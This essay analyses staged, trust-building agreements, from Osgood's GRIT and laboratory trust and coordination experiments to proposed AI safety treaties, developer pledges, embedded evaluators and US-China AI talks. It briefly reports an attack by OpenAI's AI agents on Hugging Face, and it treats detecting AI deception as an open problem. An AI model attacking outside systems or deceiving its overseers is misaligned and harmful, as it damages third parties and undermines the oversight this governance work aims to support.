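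In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out of such deadlocks called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a small conciliatory step, invites the other to respond, and carries out the step on schedule even if the other has promised nothing. The step should be easy for the other side to verify, and it must not weaken the first side's ability to defend itself. If the other side responds, the next step can be larger. If the other side exploits the step, the first side resists and then returns to small offers.

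Osgood's method does not need inspectors at the start because the side that moves first risks only a loss it can bear. Supporters point to June 1963, when President John F. Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The Soviet Union made conciliatory moves of its own, and the two countries and Britain signed a partial test ban in August.

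Critics doubt that the gesture caused the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments the previous October and they had been negotiating about tests for years. Critics also warn that an opponent may take a concession as weakness and wait for another. Steps small enough to be safe may also leave the main danger untouched. If Iran admitted inspectors to one damaged building, for instance, the visit might ease tension without showing where the 440 kg of uranium had gone.

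## Experiments on small beginnings

Laboratory experimenters can test the effect of starting small by giving some people a small first stage, putting others straight into high stakes, and comparing the results. Historical cases don't allow this comparison, so we can't test whether the 1963 test ban would have followed without Kennedy's announcement. In most of the experiments, the players know the payoff for each outcome and are unsure only about each other.

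### Dividing a prisoner's dilemma in two

In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs of strangers play the prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how much was at stake in each round. Each player had 10 tokens over the two rounds. In each round, a player either kept that round's tokens or gave them to the partner, who received three times as many. With 4 tokens in the first round and 6 in the second, a player could keep 4 or give the partner 12, then keep 6 or give the partner 18. Two players who always gave ended with 30 tokens each, and two who always kept ended with 10 each.

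The experiment took place at the University of Wisconsin, in five sessions of 22 people. Everyone played 20 of these two-round games, each with a new partner, for a total of 1,100 games. A computer randomly chose the share of tokens to put in the second round, from none to all in steps of a tenth.

Andreoni and Samuelson assume that some people always cooperate, some never do, and others cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to. As in other models of starting small, moving tokens to the second round encourages cooperation in the first but makes betrayal more tempting in the second. Pairs should therefore earn the most when the second round is larger than the first, but not too much larger.

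The results fit this prediction. Pairs earned the most when the stakes in the second round were one and a half to two times those in the first. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson fitted a curve to the same games and estimated that the best share for the second round was 64%. On that curve, pairs with the best split earned 0.7 tokens more than pairs with equal rounds, 3.0 more than pairs with 70% of the tokens in the first round, and 3.7 more than pairs with only 10% in the first round. A very small first stage did badly, as in the example of Arden's two-stage deal.

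Dividing the stakes well helped only modestly because people did not cooperate much under any split. Each token given adds two tokens to the pair's total, so a pair's earnings show how much the two players gave. Pairs could earn from 20 to 60 tokens and averaged 28.4, so players gave away about 21% of their tokens. Over the last ten games, the average fell to 24.4, which means they gave away about 11%.

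### Players who set the split themselves

The published version of Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson's 2016 paper also reports new sessions in which the players chose the split. Two sessions of 22 people played 20 games each, and another 22 people played 40 games. Before each game, both partners proposed a split, and the computer picked one proposal at random without revealing whose it was.

At first, most players in the shorter sessions did not start small. The table sorts players by their average proposal in the first six and last six games.

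| Games | Smaller first round | Equal rounds | Larger first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six of 20 | 36% | 2% | 61% |
| Last six of 20 | 54% | 9% | 36% |
| First six of 40 | 45% | 14% | 41% |
| Last six of 40 | 64% | 9% | 27% |

Excluding proposals that put everything in one round, the average share for the second round rose from about 46% to 56% in the 20-game sessions and from 50% to 62% in the 40-game session. The split that earned the most in the 20-game sessions put 66% in the second round. Players therefore learned to start small, but slowly, and more than a quarter of those in the 40-game session were still proposing a larger first round at the end. The upward trend in the average is statistically reliable, but the samples are too small to be sure that a majority of a larger group would start small.

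Over the last ten games, pairs earned about 10% more when players set the split than when the computer did. Players avoided some of the worst splits, but that explains only part of the difference. Even when the second round held 40%, 50% or 60% of the tokens, pairs earned 19% more if a player had chosen that split than if the computer had.

In the 2016 version, Andreoni and colleagues suggested that players who propose a good split show that they understand the game, which makes a cooperative first move more convincing. They tested this with players who had proposed one of these balanced splits and then saw a different balanced split come up, so they could infer that their partner had also proposed one. In the last ten games, these players were 33 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round than players who could see that their partner had not proposed a balanced split.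 Over all 20 games, the difference was only 2 points, so players may have needed time to learn what they could infer from a proposal.

The people who proposed balanced splits may also have been more cooperative to begin with. Some balanced splits had equal rounds or a slightly larger first round, so the extra earnings are evidence for letting the parties choose a balanced schedule, not specifically for letting them choose to start small. If the effect carries over to firms, Arden and Belmont might do better to negotiate the sizes of their stages than to accept a consultant's schedule.

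### Groups that depend on their weakest member

A player in the prisoner's dilemma always gains by betraying. In a weakest-link game, a joint effort succeeds only as far as the smallest contribution allows, and nobody gains by holding back if everyone else contributes. People who refuse to contribute therefore usually doubt that the others will, rather than hoping to exploit them.

*One Step at a Time* reports an experiment with 256 people in 64 groups. In each period, every member contributed either the required amount or nothing, and the group succeeded only if everyone contributed. Some groups faced a high requirement from the start, some faced a low requirement that jumped to the high one after a few periods, and some faced a low requirement that rose gradually. In the seventh period, two-thirds of the groups with a gradual rise succeeded, compared with a third or fewer under each of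 the other schedules.

The groups that faced a sudden jump in stakes had also practised at low stakes, so practice alone cannot explain why the gradual groups did better. It seems to matter how far the stakes rise above the level at which a group has already succeeded.

The experiment's payments were small, about $3, and the researchers asked only 24 participants what they expected others to do, so most of the evidence about beliefs comes indirectly from people's choices. *One Step at a Time* also mentions a contrary result by Theo Offerman and Ailko van der Veen, who found that raising a subsidy for contributing to a shared fund worked better when done abruptly than gradually. Both results could be right, because a sudden increase in a subsidy makes contributing more attractive, while a sudden increase in the required contribution makes it riskier.

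Low stakes might also help a group because each mistake loses little money. An experiment by Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart (1998) seemed to support this. Five of six groups reached the best outcome when they played 90 rounds, but only one of six did when they played ten. The total money was the same, so groups that played longer also had less at stake in each round. Either the extra rounds or the lower stakes could have caused the result.

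Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, varied the number of rounds and the stakes per round separately and found that neither mattered. They studied 312 people in Copenhagen, in 78 groups of four. Each person chose an effort level from 1 to 7, and the lowest choice in the group determined how much everyone could earn. Groups played either 10 or 50 rounds, for at most about $0.16 or $0.81 a round.

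| Condition | Groups that reached the best outcome |
|---|---|
| Low stakes | 4 of 36 |
| High stakes | 3 of 42 |
| 10 rounds | 3 of 38 |
| 50 rounds | 4 of 40 |

The sample was large enough to detect a much smaller effect than the one in 1998. In the 50-round groups, players with low stakes changed their effort more often than those with high stakes, but this did not improve coordination. Gärtner and colleagues later announced ten more rounds, all at high stakes. Effort rose briefly and then fell, even in groups that had played for high stakes all along, so the higher stakes probably did not cause the rise.

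This null result does not contradict *One Step at a Time*, because no group in Copenhagen faced a gradual rise in stakes. But it counts against the idea that people coordinate well just because the stakes are low. Raising the stakes slowly is unlikely to help a group that fails at low stakes, because it has no success to build on.

Andreoni and colleagues cite two further experiments from 2016, by Yoshio Kamijo, Hiroki Ozono and Kazumi Shimizu, in which rising stakes helped groups coordinate or contribute to a common good. They also cite a 2006 experiment in which Roberto Weber found that groups coordinated better when they grew slowly. A large agreement might therefore start with few members as well as small commitments.

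### When gradual trust costs more than it saves

An early experiment by Ken Binmore and colleagues found that people were more willing to trust a random partner with a large amount if they had first risked smaller ones. This does not show whether the two sides gain overall from having small steps available. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) tested that question in *Building trust* by removing the small steps.

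In their game, a sender decides whether to trust a receiver, who can then return or betray that trust. If the sender declines, the sender earns 24 points and the receiver 15. If the sender trusts fully, the sender earns 56 and the receiver 42 when the trust is returned, but the sender earns 0 and the receiver 80 when it is betrayed. In the gradual version, the sender can also choose low or medium trust. Betrayal after low trust leaves the sender with 20 points, only 4 fewer than after declining. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender must trust fully or not at all.

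The experiment involved 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz, who earned about €33 on average. After each round, a pair had a 3 in 4 chance of playing another. Receivers' points also shrank by a third every round, which gave them less reason to protect their reputations. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always returned trust, and the senders knew this.

Kartal and colleagues compared the gradual and all-or-nothing versions under four sets of conditions. The table shows the share of the possible joint gain that pairs achieved, where 0 means they earned what they would have without any trust and 1 means trust was always full and the receiver always returned it. It also shows the share of human receivers who would have to be trustworthy for full trust to be worthwhile. The figures leave out each session's first ten pairings, when the players were still learning.

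| Conditions | Share that must be trustworthy | Gradual | All or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Larger loss from betrayal | 15.0% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gain from trust | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gain, plus three computers that always betray | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

The gradual version did significantly worse in the baseline and significantly better in the harshest conditions. The other two differences were not statistically significant. In the baseline, most senders were willing to trust fully if they had no smaller option, so the small steps mainly delayed the gains. In the harshest conditions, 61% of senders in the all-or-nothing version never trusted during the first two rounds. With small steps available, most of them were willing to begin.

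The players behaved much as the theory of starting small predicts. Between 54% and 69% of senders in the gradual version began with low trust. Many receivers wrote afterwards that they had copied the reliable computer, hoping the sender would trust them with more.

In theory, extra options cannot hurt a sender, who can always ignore them. In practice, senders did significantly better with small steps only in the harshest conditions. Even there, the steps only prevented losses, leaving senders with about what they would have earned without trusting anyone.

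One reason is that receivers tended to betray full trust more often when the sender could have chosen less. Kartal and colleagues suggest that when many senders test their partners, receivers may conclude that betrayal is normal and that nobody expects them to be decent. Alternatively, the extra options may make players think harder about which choice earns them the most. We can't tell from the data which explanation is right. If testing offends honest partners, Belmont's one-site trial could make Arden slightly less reliable, a drawback that the usual models of starting small don't include.

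Starting high can also work when both sides know the relationship will end. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Brown, Armin Falk and Ernst Fehr (2004) with employers and workers who interacted for a fixed number of rounds. The successful pairs had high wages and high effort from the beginning. As the end approaches, each side has less future business to lose, so they have less reason to save the largest stakes for last.

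### Which refusals the experiments explain

The experiments mostly concern distrust, one of Belmont's four possible reasons for refusing the full agreement. In all of them except the weakest-link games, one player can gain by betraying another, and the stages let players learn about their partners or give them a reason to cooperate. In the weakest-link games, players have nothing to gain from betrayal but are still unsure what the others will do.

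John Duffy, Jack Ochs and Lise Vesterlund (2007) tested the kind of gradual contribution that Schelling recommended. People gave more to a shared fund when they could contribute over several rounds than when they could contribute only once. But giving rose by a similar amount when people could not respond to what the others had given, so Schelling's explanation, that each side tests the other's good faith, cannot fully explain the increase.

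The evidence on large losses is limited. In the all-or-nothing version of Kartal and colleagues' game, the share of senders who never trusted in the first two rounds rose only from 22% to 25% when the loss from betrayal was 20 points larger. This suggests that a somewhat larger loss deters few people, but the sums were far too small to threaten anyone's finances.

None of these experiments varies how confident people are in their estimates of the world. Andreoni and Samuelson assume that multiplying all the payoffs in a one-round game would not change how people play it. The assumption would fail for a party whose confidence depends on the stakes, but their experiment does not test it, because the total stakes were always the same.

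The gradual treatment in *One Step at a Time* would be more relevant to confidence if the groups faced the same rising requirement but learned nothing about one another's contributions until the end. If they still contributed more than groups that faced the high requirement from the start, learning about the other members could not be the reason. Members might be more willing to make each small increase than one large one, or the early contributions might have made them more compliant, as in the foot-in-the-door experiments.

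Experimenters could avoid the complication of other people by using a bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. They could offer some participants one large bet and others the same bet as twenty small tickets, offered one after another and settled by a single draw at the end, so that nobody learned anything between tickets. If people often bought all twenty tickets but refused the large bet, they would be behaving like Belmont's directors. Repeating the offers with an urn whose balls everyone had counted would show whether a lack of confidence was the reason.

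### From laboratory sums to large ones

The high stakes in Copenhagen were five times the low ones, but the most a player could earn in a round was still less than a dollar. Few people would demand better evidence before risking 81 cents than before risking 16. The null result is therefore weak evidence about whether Belmont's directors should be more cautious with $20 million than with $1 million. The Wisconsin players could not lose their own money, since the worst outcome paid them nothing.

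These players also differ from most negotiators because they played repeatedly. The players in Wisconsin had 20 or 40 chances to find a good split, and many had not found one by the end. Two governments may negotiate a major treaty only once. Their expert advice and extra time to think could replace some of that practice, but their first attempt may be more like the players' first six games than the last ones.

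Putting about two-thirds of the stakes in the second round worked best for a particular group of students in a game that tripled every gift and had exactly two rounds, so the same split may not work best elsewhere. Another split might have been better if more people always betrayed, or if the temptation to betray were larger. The comparison in Kartal and colleagues' experiment is easier to apply to other settings because it depends on whether a party would refuse to deal at all if it could not start small, which a party can ask itself. If it would accept the full agreement anyway, the drawbacks of a long series of tests may outweigh the benefits.

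Microcredit offers a way to study this at much higher stakes than in the laboratory, because even a loan of a few hundred dollars could be a large part of a borrower's yearly income. Lenders in poor countries commonly make a very small first loan and raise the limit after each repayment. Critics could argue that the first loans are too small to help and that most borrowers would have repaid larger ones. Kartal and colleagues knew of no field study showing that such steep schedules are best, and they suggested varying the schedule in the field. A lender could assign first loans of different sizes at random and compare repayment and borrowers' incomes over several years.

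## Staged safety agreements between AI developers and between states

A lender can watch a borrower repay several small loans before risking a large one. AI developers and governments may get fewer chances to test each other this way, because AI systems keep improving during negotiations. Several leading AI companies have agreed to let outsiders examine their safety work, but none has signed a binding limit on how powerful a system it may train. The United States and China have likewise agreed to warn each other about AI accidents, but not to restrict AI development.

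Developers train an AI model by running large amounts of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting billions of its internal numbers. Models become more capable when developers use more computing power or find better algorithms. Artificial superintelligence would be a system substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Some researchers fear that developers will build it before anyone knows how to align it, which means making it pursue the goals people intend.

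### Why a developer accepts evaluators and refuses a limit

A developer that stops while others continue could lose its lead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. For a company whose value depends on being ahead, that would be the kind of large loss Belmont's directors feared. The developer also could not recover the time it had lost, so rivals that had not yet joined could demand better terms from it.

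Doubt about rivals is fear of an unreliable partner. A rival could promise to stop and continue in a building that nobody inspects.

Being unsure how large the risk is counts as a lack of confidence. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

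Suppose a catastrophe would cost a state 1,000 units, and a binding limit would cost 20 and remove the danger. The limit is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above 2%. The state's best estimate is 5%, but at these stakes it relies only on a range from 0.1% to 20%. The limit's expected net benefit could then be anywhere from −19 to +180. Under unanimity, the state prefers an option only if it is better across the whole range, so it has no preference here and keeps the status quo. Outside evaluators might cost 0.05 and reduce the chance of catastrophe by a tenth. The state accepts them because they are worth their cost even if the chance of catastrophe is only 0.1%.

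However, evaluators impose a much smaller burden than the limit relative to the protection they give, so a state that applied the same range to every decision would also accept them and hesitate over the limit. To find out whether low confidence explains the hesitation, a negotiator would have to offer a limit a hundredth of the size, with a hundredth of the burden and benefit. A state that relied on a range from 3% to 8% at those lower stakes would accept.

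The states in this example are already in a race, so a state that waits for high confidence may be as exposed as the town below the cracked dam.

### A treaty in six stages

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, until they can make it safe. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Inspectors would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Governments would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

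Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, so they describe one way governments might build up to it. They call it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The table lists their stages, with an assessment of what the parties could undo.

| Stage | What the parties give up | What somebody checks | What the parties could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: first declarations | The option of striking critical infrastructure first with AI-driven cyberattacks, and some secrecy about chips | Very little, though governments begin tracking chips and studying ways to verify | Almost everything except the disclosures |
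| Two: regular disclosure | Secrecy about the purpose and abilities of major systems, the sites of data centres, and large training runs before they start | Each government can compare the other's reports with its own intelligence | Either can stop reporting, but the other still knows where its data centres are |
| Three: negotiation and trials | Some privacy, while the two sides try out checks on chips | Whether the checks can show what chips are doing | Either can leave the talks, and both keep the methods |
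| Four: the limits take effect | Large training runs, unmonitored chip clusters and some research | Where the chips are, how owners use them, and what researchers are working on | A state can leave after a year's notice, but has to surrender or disable its large clusters |
| Five: preparation | Money and further years of delay | Compliance with the same limits | Governments can lift the limits but cannot recover the time |
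| Six: building superintelligence | The protection of the halt | Whether the solutions from Stage Five work | Possibly nothing |

Nearly all the burden on AI developers comes in Stage Four. In the earlier stages, the parties mostly exchange information, so a government could complete them and still face almost the whole decision at once. Stage Four is like Belmont's control centre, except that here the lighter stages come first and can provide evidence before it begins.

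Stage Four also removes most of a state's right to leave the treaty. A state that leaves has to help the others confirm that it can no longer build dangerous systems. If it tries to build them anyway, the draft allows other states to respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues include these terms because a single state that left and built superintelligence could endanger everyone. But a government that would join only if it could leave later has a strong reason to stop at Stage Three.

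Scher and colleagues also mention stronger barriers to leaving, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's large clusters. These would work like the deposits in the wall-building deal, but they would raise the stakes of joining, because a state could lose its chips if it were falsely accused.

Negotiators could instead divide Stage Four. The first cap might sit above the largest training run completed so far, so that it would restrict developers little when they accepted it, and later caps could be lower. But nobody knows how much computing power makes a system dangerous, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low cap. A cap that every developer could accept today might be too high to prevent a catastrophe.

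Stage Six reverses the usual advice to leave the largest stake until last. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might wait for alignment researchers to build a record of success over many years. But if the researchers had tested only systems weaker than superintelligence, that record would leave some doubt about the case that matters most, as Belmont's low-stakes inspections did.

### Checking what the chips are doing

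Inspectors may be able to verify limits on AI training because training needs thousands of expensive chips from a few manufacturers. Under the draft treaty, governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections, and track each new chip from the factory. Owners could keep their chips and run existing AI models on them. But any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

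If each of those 16 chips performed 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a hidden cluster of the permitted size would take about four years to reach the training cap. A violator who wanted to get there sooner would need many more chips, which are harder to hide.

Inspectors would then have to tell whether the owner of a declared cluster was training a new model or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, and hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later replace some visits. Those devices are still in early development, and they cannot help with a cluster that nobody has found.

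Algorithms are harder to inspect than chips. Historically, the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the hidden cluster could match the original result in less than eight weeks, and a legal training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing power three years earlier. The draft restricts research partly to prevent these gains. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Even so, checking what people are thinking about is more intrusive than counting chips, and probably less reliable.

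Detection also has to be quick. A government that received a complaint under the draft would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, compared with up to ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a state with enough chips could break the treaty openly and finish its work before the others stopped it. Destroying the chips would give the others a decade or more to respond, but it would also end many useful services. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips, which makes the treaty easier to accept but a breach more dangerous.

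### Promises that wait for a threshold

A developer that doubts the danger may still promise to act if the danger appears. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky set out the general form of such a promise, which is that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay training or release until it does. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to prevent users from obtaining that help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

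This form of promise suits people who disagree about the risk. If a developer would lose 20 units from a delay, one that sees a 2% chance of reaching the threshold expects to lose 0.4 units, and one that sees a 50% chance expects to lose 10. The sceptical developer can sign because it expects to lose very little.

When a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to bear the full cost of 20, at a time when its model is more valuable and its rivals are probably close behind. A developer that measures stakes by its expected cost therefore makes the promise when stakes are low but has to keep it when they are high. It may also have had no practice at bearing part of the cost, whereas Belmont could learn from one site before deciding on the next.

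Some AI companies' safety policies allow their commitments to depend on what other developers do. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has said that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Such clauses protect a careful developer from losing to a careless rival, but they also mean that one careless developer could release several others from their promises.

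### Anthropic's revised pause pledge

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one of the clearest promises of this kind in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would pause training if its models' capabilities exceeded its ability to make them safe. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped that promise. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

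Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It also said that tests had not clearly shown whether models had crossed its thresholds, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company could not meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes regular published reports on risk.

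Critics saw the change as proof that voluntary pauses fail when developers have a lot to lose by pausing. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without firm thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Making a pause depend on having a lead also releases every developer from the commitment in a close race, when they have the most reason to cut corners.

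Anthropic's argument about pausing alone is still serious. Even Scher and colleagues, who want a halt lasting decades, think a pause by the whole United States would achieve little unless others joined. Also, no rival had promised anything in return for the original pledge, so it was not an agreement and Anthropic had no partner to let down.

The revision is therefore poor evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a mutual deal. A partner that cooperates only if others do would have made this change, and so would one that keeps its promises only while they are easy to keep. Verified limits on several developers would help distinguish the two, because the first kind of partner would comply and the second might not. The revision is stronger evidence about unilateral pledges. Anthropic could rewrite its policy whenever it chose, with no penalty except to its reputation, so other developers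 should have given the original pledge little weight when predicting what it would do at high stakes.

### Three steps towards a slower pace

Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, developers' increasing use of AI to build its own successors had persuaded him, as had an attack by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei did not ask for a halt. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.

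| Amodei's proposal | What the parties would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each leading developer gives outsiders ongoing access like an employee's | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has signed narrower agreements |
| Industry coordination | Developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with no limit on pace |
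| Global cooperation | Democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones | The United States and China have agreed to hold talks and set up an incident channel |

This order fits a staged agreement because a developer can admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and the evaluators can then report whether it is keeping to a limit. Amodei expects coordination among companies to go better as a result. Some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government help, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

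Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the offer on evaluators, which was the least demanding part of the plan. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that every company observed could preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a reason for someone other than the leader to set the pace, but it does not make the proposal wrong, since a leader can sincerely want a slower race.

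### What evaluators can and cannot show

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, a company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, has an internal team check that monitoring, works with an outside auditor or evaluator, and appoints independent board members to oversee these measures. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed, while those of Microsoft, AMD and several other companies attended without signing. President Donald Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

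The accord includes no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. If two companies' evaluators use different tests, neither company can easily tell whether the other is being as careful as it is. The signatories also did not agree on what should come next. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary, says a new federal task force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, but that report may or may not lead to a further stage.

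Access during development matters because some risks appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. A model might also cause harm inside its developer's own systems, and some risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Evaluators who see only the final model can miss these risks, just as inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss activity elsewhere.

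Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not publish all the evidence because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine such evidence in private and publish their conclusions. Rival developers would need the same arrangement to check compliance with a shared limit without revealing their methods to one another.

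Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Its arrangement with Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, is in tension with this. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

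OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements do not provide the employee-level access that Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which requires less of companies. The agreements may become a pilot for something broader.

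An earlier dispute raised doubts about how freely OpenAI's staff could talk to such assessors. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputed this. Evaluators who rely on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to speak to them.

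Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test developers' specific safety claims and report publicly on whether the claims hold. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. None of these arrangements limits training, so even perfect evaluators could confirm only that a developer was doing what it had chosen to do.

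### Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China have followed a similar course. In 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they scheduled the next round of talks for November.

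Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. After the meeting, he said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That commitment goes further than the nuclear understanding but would be hard to verify, because an inspector cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a recommendation or simply approved it.

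These measures belong to the first two stages of Scher and colleagues' scenario. Even the incident channel needs preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Those domestic reports would be useful later, because a government that never hears about accidents in its own laboratories could not credibly promise another government that those laboratories were obeying a limit.

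Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it behind. The United States fears that any slowdown would let China overtake it.

The leaders also left larger disputes unsettled. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on AI chips. It quotes a consultant, George Chen, who suggests that both sides may prefer to start with something easier, such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. A record of buying soybeans on time would be some evidence of whether each government keeps its word, but almost no evidence of whether it would stop a secret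 training run.

### Opponents of slowing down

Trump has accepted the accord and the talks but rejects limits. At the Shenzhen summit he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow anything to stifle it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). If he thinks a limit would leave the United States worse off even on his best estimate of the risk, low confidence is not the obstacle, and he could refuse each smaller part of a divided limit for the same reason.

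The Chinese newspaper Global Times also rejected Amodei's proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the newspaper as calling the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve American dominance. Amodei does want to keep advanced chips from China and prevent it from overtaking the United States during any slowdown. China can read the whole schedule before taking the first step, so it has a reason to refuse even the easy parts if the schedule leaves it permanently behind. American negotiators could address this by stating what China would gain at each later stage, though Amodei's critics in Washington would probably object to giving China anything.

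Slowing AI development could also delay cures. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a two-year delay could mean two more years of deaths from diseases that AI would have cured. He responds that progress would still seem fast and that recklessness could cause great harm. How far this justifies delay depends on how much danger an extra year of work would remove, which nobody has measured.

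Scher and colleagues raise the opposite objection, that a short slowdown may not be enough. They do not think anyone can be confident of solving alignment in a few years, even with AI systems doing much of the research. Staging cannot settle this disagreement by itself, but early stages could produce relevant evidence. For instance, the case for a short slowdown would be stronger if a year of slower development produced reliable ways to detect deception by AI models, but if the year produced nothing, developers would have to consider a longer slowdown.

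### When the stakes rise by themselves

In the models of starting small, the partners decide when to raise the stakes. AI developers and states do not have that control unless they have already agreed to limit development. While they work through declarations and trials, their systems may become more capable, and they may have more to gain from cheating.

Governments move slowly compared with AI development. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Rapid growth also makes good behaviour in early stages less informative. In Hua and Watson's model, bad agents wait to betray when the stakes are rising fast enough, and a party whose gain from cheating doubles each year has a strong reason to wait. Until it cheated, it would admit evaluators, answer the hotline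 and attend the talks, just as a reliable party would.

The early stages of an agreement can build the tools for checking the later ones. Suppose the gain from secretly breaking a training limit is 10 today and doubles every year, and a party that gets caught loses future cooperation worth 100. The chance of catching a violation is 5% today but rises to 25%, 50%, 70% and 80% over the four years after governments start working on verification. A limit holds if the expected loss from cheating at least equals the gain.

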